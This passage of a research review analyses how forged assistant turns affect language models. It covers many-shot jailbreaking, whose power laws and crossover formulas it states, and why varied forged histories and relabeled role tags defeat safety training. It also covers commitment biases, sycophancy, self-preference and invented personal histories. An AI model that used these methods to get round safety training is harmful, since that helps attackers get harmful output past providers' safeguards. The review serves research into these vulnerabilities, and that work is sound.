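| 64 | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 73% |

The crossover point is the number of examples at which the log odds reach zero:

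N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Here the crossover is 6² = 36 examples for b = −6 and 9² = 81 for b = −9. The second model starts about twenty times less likely to show the behavior, yet it reaches even odds with only 2.25 times as many examples. Steering it with a·m = 3 would cancel the difference in b and lower its crossover to 36.

The researchers tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, which covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 forged chat exchanges in which the assistant's answers fit the trait. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The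 formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the traits after a few examples.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, so the results show that it can predict the effect of a new strength on a model and trait already included in the fit. They don't show that it can predict the behavior of a new model or the effect of a much longer history. The formula also has four free parameters per fit and describes average behavior over many prompts. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed answers toward chance, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

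Both formulas can also correlate highly with the data over a hundred or so examples and still disagree about very long histories. In the belief-dynamics model, the negative log-likelihood of the target answer eventually falls faster than any power law. In the law that Anil and colleagues fitted, it keeps falling as a power law or levels off at a floor. This difference matters a great deal for predicting what a few thousand forged turns would do.

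### How literally to take the Bayesian account

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) present direct evidence against the strict version of the Bayesian account. They tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. If such a learner expects 70% of future answers to be "yes" and then sees more answers drawn at random from its own predictions, its estimate may go up or down, but on average it must stay at 70%. In three experiments, they found violations of this property. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

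That result rules out the claim that the description is exact, but it may still hold approximately. The discount N^(−α) also suggests that the description is only approximate, because Bigelow and colleagues added it to match observed behavior and did not derive it from Bayes' rule. The discount might be the correct way to treat examples that partly repeat one another, but that would need its own test.

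Some effects of long histories also don't seem to come from evidence about the speaker. In Kim and colleagues' tests, meaningless filler sometimes weakened the safety behavior of Llama models, but such filler is hardly evidence that an assistant complies with dangerous requests. Some other process, perhaps a general loss of reliability in long contexts, must contribute to these results.

### Circuits that copy patterns

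The rival explanation is based on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head attends to whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared, and makes the same continuation more likely. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter" after the next "Harry". A long run of compliant replies contains many patterns that these heads can copy, including opening phrases and the general format of an answer.

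*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports the original evidence that these heads matter. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small models that had only attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They called the evidence only suggestive for small models that also had the other layers used in practical systems, and they did not run these experiments on their largest models.

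Later work attributed much of in-context learning to other attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this encoding, called the function vector, to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replacing the output of selected heads with its average value and then measuring how well the model could answer a question after ten examples.

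Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance much more than disabling induction heads. Because the two kinds of head resemble each other, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, this time disabling each kind while sparing the heads that also scored highest as the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then hurt performance little more than disabling random heads.

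The earlier study reached a different answer largely because it used a different measure, comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. On that measure, induction heads do matter more in most of the models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, but that no function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

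Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained a standard model with 3 billion parameters and two variants that reuse layers. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt learning from a few examples more than disabling induction heads did. When the models predicted ordinary text, the damage from disabling function-vector heads soon leveled off, but the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position in the text and eventually became the larger of the two in both variants. Copying may therefore matter more in a history of 50,000 tokens than in a prompt with ten examples, though these measurements stopped at about 4,000 tokens.

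A much simpler mechanism than Bayesian inference can also produce a power law, so finding one doesn't show that a model is doing Bayesian inference. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a toy model in which one attention head averages a summary of every example and the later layers use only that average. The average varies less as examples accumulate, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. This mechanism always gives an exponent of 1, but the exponents the team measured varied with the task and model size. They left testing whether real models work this way to future research.

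### Telling inference from copying

Some existing results are evidence against the simplest form of copying, in which a circuit repeats the most common earlier answer. In the personality questions that Bigelow and colleagues used, "yes" fits the trait half the time and "no" the other half. Such a circuit would score 50%, but the models scored close to 100%, so they must have related each answer to the content of its question.

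The Bayesian account also explains why a varied history got Claude 2.0 to help with deception in Anil and colleagues' tests, while a history about discrimination alone did not. A history about discrimination fits an assistant with one narrow failing as well as it fits one that helps with anything, but a varied history fits only the second. If the effect came from copying compliant phrases, both histories should have worked. A circuit that copies more abstract patterns might still produce the difference, so this too is evidence against only a crude version of the copying theory.

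Function-vector heads make the Bayesian and mechanistic explanations even harder to separate. A vector that encodes the task shown by the examples could be how a network stores its current estimate of which hypothesis is true. The Bayesian formula would then describe what the network computes, and the heads would help compute it, so only an account based on copying surface patterns would compete with the Bayesian one.

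Two experiments could separate that account from inference:

- **Disabling heads.** Researchers could disable induction heads in a safety-trained model and measure its response to 1, 10, 100 and 500 forged exchanges. If the slope flattened, copying would be carrying much of the effect. If the slope survived but disappeared without function-vector heads, some representation of the task would be doing the work. The models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, like those of Kapl and colleagues, were plain text predictors without safety training, and none of the tests involved harmful requests.
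- **Explaining the turns away.** The same forged replies could follow a statement that accounts for them, for example that an actor wrote the assistant's lines for a training film. Under the Bayesian account, the replies should then have less effect, as the insecure code did when users had asked for it. Surface copying should continue much as before, because the text available to copy is unchanged.

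### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) built a general argument on the same arithmetic in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their theorem requires more than the popular version of the argument, in which a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior to which the model gives nonzero probability.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

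P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

The weight w is the bad component's share before any prompt, and it must be above zero. The bad component's average score must stay at or below some fixed negative number after every possible prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence must on average raise the log odds in favor of that component by more than a fixed amount β.

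Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below that negative number plus ε, for any ε above zero. The required length, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The reasoning is the same as for posterior odds. The bad component starts with log odds of about −log(1/w), and each sentence adds β. If log(1/w) = 20 (so w is about two in a billion), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences would be enough. These values of log(1/w) and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama models and traits they examined, which were 18 to 30 and 5 to 20 respectively.

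The researchers also tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to express an unwanted trait, then gave the original model sentences that the copy had generated. The original began to show the trait after about three sentences, as they had estimated, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The traits tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from helping with weapons.

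Another theorem, about conversations, helps explain why forged turns are useful to an attacker. In a real conversation, a well-trained model's early replies are usually refusals or other good behavior. Those replies stay in the context as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more text to outweigh them. An attacker who can write the assistant's turns keeps the real refusals out of the context and can make every assistant turn favor the bad component.

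How much the argument establishes depends on its premises.

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others. The substantive assumption is that one of them stays bad whatever the prompt. A model might produce an insult in one sentence per million, at random and regardless of what came before. The insult has nonzero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely, because no component of the model is consistently insulting. The popular version of the claim is false for such a model. Real language models do adopt consistent characters, so the assumption is plausible for them. Still, nobody can extract the components, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, and their fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in.

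**Distinguishability.** One experiment estimated β at about 20, using the unmodified chat model as a proxy for the good component. Another used the same chat model as a proxy for the whole mixture, so the estimates are rough. It is also doubtful that each sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, later examples add less. If α is below 1, the total still grows without limit, so enough examples will overcome any starting point. If α were above 1, the total would approach a ceiling, and no number of examples would overcome a low enough starting point. Their fitted curves imply that α is below 1, but only for histories of up to 128 examples.

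Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without alignment training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behavior rarer at the start but easier to bring out with the right evidence. Arora and colleagues found no such increase in learnability for Llama 3.1 8B. The two results come from different models and measures, so the conjecture remains open.

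The premise of Bayesian updating is safer than the findings of Falck and colleagues might suggest. A language model assigns a probability to every complete sequence of tokens. If that distribution is a mixture, the weights of its components must change with the prompt exactly according to Bayes' rule. The martingale test checks a further requirement that the theorem doesn't need, that the model treat examples as interchangeable.

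The theorem allows prompts of any length, but real models have a fixed context window. In principle, training could make the starting weight w so small that a prompt long enough to offset it wouldn't fit. But at β = 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by almost 150, so a hundred sentences could offset a starting weight of about 1 in 10²¹⁵. The context limit offers real protection only if the evidence per sentence is small or shrinks quickly.

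## Whether it matters that the turns are attributed to the model

A forged turn can affect a model as a pattern or as a commitment. A pattern works like any other example, so it shouldn't matter much who supplied it. A new employee who reads a hundred curt emails from colleagues may start to write curtly too. A commitment binds the model only because the words appear to be its own, just as an employee who told a client that a price was final has a reason to stand by it that a colleague doesn't have.

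The Bayesian account falls between the two. On this account, a turn is evidence about its speaker, so it should affect the next reply mainly when the same speaker gives it, whether or not that speaker is the model.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by keeping the text of a turn fixed while changing its role tag, its place in the conversation, or the prompt's description of its author.

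### Changing the role tags

A provider might try to catch many-shot jailbreaking by looking for long runs of user and assistant tags, so Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on those tags. Using the innocent questions with insulting answers, they swapped the two tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with other labels. The power law held in all three cases, with a substantially different intercept but nearly the same slope.

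A shift in the intercept changes how many exchanges an attacker needs. If the floor K is zero, multiplying C by a factor *f* has the same effect as multiplying the number of exchanges by *f*^(−1/α). With α = 0.3, as in the invented example, lowering C by 10% is equivalent to adding 42% more exchanges. The changed tags seemed to make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar formats were less like the conversations in the model's safety training.

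The attack therefore doesn't need the real assistant tag. It may still depend on the model treating the earlier answers as the assistant's, because a model can infer the roles from the conversation itself. In an appendix, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal activity at user tags and at assistant tags over 1,000 ordinary conversations to get a direction that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words and measured how closely the activity at those words lined up with that direction. Within a few exchanges, the activity at each word came to resemble the activity at the tag it had replaced. This happened even when the conversation opened with the assistant's message, which at first led the model to represent the two roles in reverse.

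The format tests also gave the answer under test the same speaker label as the earlier answers, because the researchers measured its probability within the same relabeled dialogue. A stricter test would attribute a hundred earlier answers to a named outsider and only the final answer to the assistant.

Reasoning tasks provide some evidence that examples can influence a model without any commitment to them. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong solutions in a model's context bias its later reasoning toward errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt explicitly says the solutions are wrong. A model has no reason to stay consistent with a solution labeled as wrong, so it seems to be following a pattern.

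### Sticking to a first answer

The best evidence for commitment comes from experiments with a single earlier turn. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt offered advice from another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser and had it agree with the first answer, disagree or give no answer. They either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with a placeholder.

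Their main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Its final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The table also gives results for opposing advice alone and for two follow-up experiments.

| Experiment | Changed, first answer visible | Changed, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
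| Real cities, opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with the facts in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

A model that can't see its first answer answers the question again, so some of the changes in the last column are chance variation between two attempts. Chance doesn't explain the whole effect, because seeing the answer also raised the probability the model gave to its first choice by about 0.21 compared with the hidden condition. When the adviser was silent, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden but 0.21 too high with it visible, although the visible answer added no information about the city. The researchers call this choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

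The bias also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden. When the adviser was silent, GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer (0.7%, against 35.2% when the answer was hidden). When the adviser disagreed, it usually changed its answer even if the answer was visible (83.8%, against 87.9% when hidden).

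The visible answers in these experiments were genuine, but each was only a letter in a fixed phrase. By the identical-transcript argument, a forged turn with the same letter would have the same effect. To learn the effect of forgery, we therefore need to know what happens when the letter is different.

### A planted answer and a borrowed one

Kumaran and colleagues tried this on a task the models could do perfectly, picking the even number from a pair. In one condition, they replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one and presented it as the model's own. The model abandoned the forged answer 74.5% of the time, but changed a genuine, correct answer only 8.8% of the time.

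This rules out the simplest explanation of the bias, that the model copies whatever answer it sees without rereading the question. It also shows that a forged commitment can have only a weak effect when the model can easily check it. The model kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, but these figures average over all the kinds of advice, some of which supported the wrong answer.

The experiment doesn't show how a forged answer would affect the model on a hard question. To test that, the researchers would have needed to plant the other latitude in the city task, where the model is often unsure. The model might stick to a plausible wrong latitude as firmly as it stuck to its own choice. The same may be true of forged claims that are hard to check, such as a stated preference.

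The experiment with invented cities tested another explanation for the bias, that models rely more on text in their context than on facts stored in their weights. The researchers listed 400 made-up cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so the context contained both the first answer and the facts. The bias was about as large as before.

In the most direct test of attribution, the prompt presented the first answer as coming from a different language model of similar size, and the bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared. The model switched from the first answer 33.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 31.3% of the time when it couldn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is biased toward keeping an answer only if the answer is its own.

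That conclusion may be right, but the new prompt changed more than the author's name. It also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt didn't comment on the accuracy of the model's own answer. The model may have ignored the other model's answer because of that comment. It is also odd that the answer had no measurable influence, since a similar model's choice should be some evidence about which latitude is right. A fairer test would describe both sources as equally reliable, or the accuracy of both as unknown.

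Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that the model uses its visible answer as a proxy for the evidence that produced it, treating "I chose b" as a sign that there were good reasons for b. Authorship could therefore matter even if the model has nothing like a wish to be consistent. Both explanations predict that the model will keep its answer, and both depend on the answer being attributed to the model.

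### Judging and correcting its own text

Attribution also affects how a model evaluates text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. The models tended to rate the same action more favorably when it appeared in an assistant turn than in a user's message. The effect was strongest when the rating model had written the text itself. It was usually weaker, and often absent, when the text came from people or other models.

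A forged turn may therefore get less of this leniency than a genuine one. That is compatible with the identical-transcript argument, because text by another author usually differs from what the model would have written. The leniency seems to depend on both the role tag and the text.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the text in a user's message had little effect on its ratings. In the city experiment, by contrast, Kumaran and colleagues removed the bias by telling the model that an answer was not its own, although the answer apparently still stood in the model's turn. A statement about authorship may be able to cancel an attribution that the role tag creates, but not create one itself. An experiment could test this by combining each statement with text in each position.

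Models also correct fewer errors in text that appears to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model recovers from an error when the same error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers 60% of the time from the user's error and 21% of the time from its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The models had not made these errors themselves, so the effect doesn't require real authorship.

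However, the errors in the reply were prefilled, so the result doesn't transfer directly to forged turns. A model starts a new reply after a user's error but has to continue from a prefilled one. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of an error's apparent author from that of its position, and limits his claim to "conversational role."

He attributes the blind spot mainly to training data rather than to commitment. In the datasets he examined for ordinary chat models, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however", compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Models trained to reason had a small or negative blind spot, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the other models by 89.3%. The other models seem to have learned that assistant text rarely contains self-corrections, which would produce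 the same behavior as commitment to an earlier statement.

There is causal evidence that the model's representation of roles matters. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui computed the average difference in internal activity between processing an error in the model's reply and processing one in the user's message. When Tsui subtracted this difference while the model processed an error in its reply, the model corrected more of these errors. The effect of "Wait" hardly involved this difference, so a model can recover from its apparent errors in at least two ways.

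### Genuine histories

If genuine earlier replies have the same effects, forgery just makes deliberate use of something that happens in ordinary conversations. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs of this in agents that worked through mazes, web tasks and other environments over many rounds. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3 and 58.6, but GPT-4o-mini's scores were much closer, at 64.6 and 66.0.

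Each token of a new reply attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, as expected if the model were imitating them. As the history grew, attention to earlier replies rose while attention to user messages stayed roughly level. Wan and colleagues interpret this as the model treating its own past replies as examples. But the attention pattern is only a correlation, and long histories can hurt performance in other ways. All the earlier replies carried the assistant tag, so we can't tell from this result whether replies by somebody else would have the same effect.

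Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured persistence directly. They gave three open models 20-turn conversations of separate questions and checked each reply for one of three behaviors: refusal, factual error (hallucination), or undue deference to the user (sycophancy). They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behavior present or behavior absent, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

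For refusal, let R mean that the model refuses and A that it answers. The four transition probabilities form a two-by-two matrix, and its trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P(R | R) + P(A | A) = 1 + P(R | R) − P(R | A)

The second form follows because P(A | A) = 1 − P(R | A). If the previous reply makes no difference, P(R | R) equals P(R | A) and the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means the model refuses more often after a refusal than after an answer. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, which gives a trace of 1.57.

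The mean trace over six sets of questions was 1.31, and refusal was the most persistent behavior, with a trace of about 1.6. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four sets without refusals. The histories were only partly genuine, because the researchers wrote the example reply that opened every conversation and the model wrote only the later ones.

### Persistence without influence

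The main problem with these figures is the order of the questions. To keep each conversation on topic, Simhi and colleagues followed every question with the most similar one they hadn't yet used. Similar questions tend to get similar replies whatever came before. If a conversation consisted of a long block of dangerous requests and a long block of harmless ones, a model that completely ignored its history would refuse all the dangerous requests and answer all the harmless ones, and the trace would be close to 2.

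Two further analyses help separate the effect of the history from the effect of similarity between questions. One repeated the experiment with the questions in random order. The other, on Llama 3.1 8B only, compared replies to questions that had appeared both after a reply with the behavior and after one without it. The last column below sums the pairs of probabilities reported for that comparison.

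| Behavior and question set | Similar questions | Random order | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Factual errors, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
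| Mean | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

When the questions are in random order, one question doesn't help predict the next, so any remaining persistence should come from the history. Very little remained, with the models on SORRY-Bench refusing 75% of the time after a refusal and 66% after an answer. Simhi and colleagues conclude that history has a strong influence only when the conversation stays on one topic. But persistence would also drop if the similarity of the questions had produced most of the original effect. Shuffling removes both possible causes at once, so the result can't distinguish between them.

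The repeated questions are more informative because the question stays the same and the conversation stays on topic. The mean trace was about 1.10, so most of the original excess over 1 disappeared here too, and refusal was no longer the most persistent behavior. Even 1.10 may be too high, because if the analysis pooled all the questions, a request surrounded by dangerous ones would still have followed refusals more often than a milder request did.

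The earlier conversation has some influence on whether Llama refuses. Llama refused at times and answered at others for about 10% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. The software always chose the most probable token, so the difference had to come from the earlier conversation.

Simhi and colleagues also argue that a model's internal geometry traps it in a behavior. They measured the angle between the model's average internal states with and without a behavior, and found that behaviors with larger angles had higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). But in random order, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell almost to 1. The angle seems to measure how distinct refusing and answering are inside the model, and that difference alone doesn't make either behavior persist.

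### Which effects need attribution

The effect of many examples doesn't depend on the real assistant tag, and probably doesn't depend on commitment either. It may still depend on one consistent speaker being identifiable, which the substitute tags allowed. Genuine replies can probably serve as examples in the same way, but their influence from one turn to the next looks modest when the questions are held fixed.

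Attribution matters more for a single turn. A model probably tends to keep an earlier answer only when the answer appears to be its own, though the evidence is one experiment with a flawed comparison. Models rate text leniently mainly when it is in an assistant turn and they really wrote it. For a model to fail to correct an error, the error only has to be in its reply, and the position may matter rather than the attribution.

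One forged turn is therefore enough to exploit commitment, provided the model could plausibly have said it and can't easily check it. Exploiting a pattern takes many more turns, but they don't need the assistant tag.

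## How forged turns change what a model says about itself

A forged turn can also change how a model answers questions about its name and maker, its traits, its goals, and its past conduct. The truth of each answer depends on something different. A model's name and maker are facts about the product, which no conversation can alter. A trait is a tendency that shows up across many conversations, and a goal is something the model would pursue if it had the choice. Past conduct is the only one of the four for which the conversation record is the main evidence, so a forged turn about it corrupts the evidence as well as the answer.

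### Traits

The most thorough results come from the personality questionnaires in the many-shot jailbreaking study. Anil and colleagues took 2,000 yes/no questions for each trait from a public collection. After roughly 128 forged exchanges, all five models gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time. The researchers tested only Claude 2.0 on four more traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism, the view that the ends justify the means, and the pursuit of resources. It adopted all four almost completely, also after roughly 128 exchanges.

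A changed answer shows that the model worked out from the examples which answers fit the trait and applied this to new questions. It doesn't show that the model would act like a psychopath, because it only answered questions. Nor does it show a lasting change, since the weights stay the same and the next conversation starts without the forged turns. The answer may not even be a self-description, because the examples also set the task of answering as a psychopath would, and a model can do this much as a novelist might fill in a personality test for a villain.

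In a small experiment reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a forged history of three exchanges, with assistant replies they had written by hand. In the first exchange, the user declares that it is "opposite day", and in the other two the assistant gives false answers to simple questions. Gemma's accuracy fell from 99% to 12% on basic science questions, and from 90% to 27% on questions about what it is, such as whether it is a large language model. The obvious explanation is that Gemma was following a rule about how to answer, and a similar rule could also explain the psychopathy results.

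The main experiments in the same study come closest so far to testing how a realistic fabricated history changes a model's description of itself. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them, changing the assistant's name to "Gemma" where necessary. One was a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered yes/no questions correctly.

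| Questions about | No history | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The answer key appears to count a denial of conscious experience as correct, which some philosophers would dispute, but the size of the change doesn't depend on who is right. Both scripts left general knowledge almost intact, so they didn't just make the model worse at answering questions in general. They mostly changed answers on their own subject, although the chakras script also affected what Gemma said it was. The question sets may have been small. The percentages fit 30 questions about what the model is and 22 about consciousness, in which case the fall from 90% to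 63% is a difference of eight answers.

A model's answers about its traits can also change with the tone of a conversation, without any forged turns. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and gave them a standard seven-question anxiety test. Scores reached the range considered moderate or severe for humans in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of sessions with a therapist who used a cognitive therapy style. Scores never reached that range with a neutral therapist or one who set firm boundaries. Claude repeatedly declined to be the client. A study of forged turns therefore needs a comparison history with the same tone but no claims about the model.

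### Name and maker

No published experiment appears to measure how often a model claims another model's name as the number of forged turns grows. The curve for psychopathy is a poor substitute, because developers often train a model to give its own name, but few train it on how to answer a narcissism questionnaire.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes one experiment that comes close to testing whether forged turns change what a model says about itself. It used models whose training data included facts about several chatbots, such as their names and habits. The researchers gave each model a history in which the assistant behaved like one of these chatbots, then asked the model for its name. The models mostly failed to give the matching name, although GPT-4o managed it for a chatbot called Pangolin. They were better at working out how the chatbot behaves. A forged turn that states a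 false name outright would be a different and probably easier test, because the model would not have to infer the name from the assistant's habits.

Any such test would also need a baseline, because models sometimes misidentify themselves even without a forged history. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects examples from earlier models. Google's Gemini Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when a user asked in Chinese, and GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 when accessed through OpenAI's API.

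The closest evidence about false identities comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* by Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025). They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked it to write one of the two names after each word. A model that always put its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones would score 100%, and a model with no preference would score 50%.

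On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o's preference disappeared, with scores of 51% and 53%. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website's system prompt identified the model and that the bare interface did not. When they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the interface which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that could reliably identify itself should have corrected it.

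This gap let the researchers assign an identity with one line in the system prompt. GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini for 94% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and for 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less consistently. Its preference for Gemini over Claude fell from 90% to 12% when told it was Claude, but its preference for Gemini over GPT fell only from 99% to 56%, close to no preference. The models also came to favor "Kingo", a made-up language model, when the prompt gave them that name.

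The line in the system prompt is a stated cue from the developer, not a forged turn, so a model that accepts it is trusting an authoritative source. A forged turn has to influence the model through words that appear to be its own. The experiment shows that a model's preferences can change to match a false identity once the model accepts it. It doesn't show whether forged turns could get a model to accept a false identity, or how many that would take.

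Lehr and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that merely mentioning a name makes a model favor it, but the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT and often strengthened the preference for the other model. The second was that the model was playing a role to please the user. When the researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, Gemini's preferences stayed the same. They take this as evidence against role-playing, but it only rules out a shallow kind, because a model playing a biased character could keep showing that bias as part of the role even after being told to be neutral.

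### Goals

There is even less evidence about goals. The many-shot study's questions on resources come closest, because a "yes" endorses gaining power or wealth. But they were tested on only one model, from 2023, and they have the same weaknesses as the psychopathy questions. It would be more informative to give a model forged turns in which it states ambitions, then ask an open question such as "What are you trying to achieve?"

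Genuine histories are a useful comparison. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, borderline safety requests and political issues. The models then took part in a debate, faced a persuader for ten rounds, read long texts or did research online, and answered the same questions again. The researchers also gave them tasks in which each action implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, implies support for veganism. These positions indicate what a model says it favors and what it would choose, though they aren't goals in the strict sense.

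| Model | Activity | Stated position changed | Chosen action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | Reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The debate figures probably overstate how changeable models are in general. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which one model complied and the other refused, so the set contains many close calls. GPT-5 changed sides in more than half of the debates, but its average position moved by 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is substantial but less dramatic. Random variation between two answers to the same question must also account for some of the changes, though not many on the political questions, where GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions after doing research.

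The models' stated positions and actions also did not always change together. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated positions in debates, while GPT-5 did the reverse. When GPT-5 and Claude faced a persuader, their stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A self-description taken after a few turns may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do after many, whether or not those turns were forged.

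### Past conduct

A model asked what it did earlier in a conversation has only the record to go on, so it tends to accept a forged turn as its own unless something about the turn leads it to disown it. The record usually contains nothing about what the model did before the conversation, and models asked about that time sometimes invent an answer.

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how often a reasoning model invents a personal past when a user describes an experience and asks for a response in kind. The model did so in about 40% of its turns, mentioning pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup. The rate was still 22% under a plain assistant prompt, so the inventions didn't depend on an instruction to play a companion. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated rule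 made no difference. These conversations contained no forged turns, and the user's disclosure prompted the inventions. But once the model has mentioned a childhood, the claim stays in the conversation as a genuine assistant turn, and later replies can build on it.

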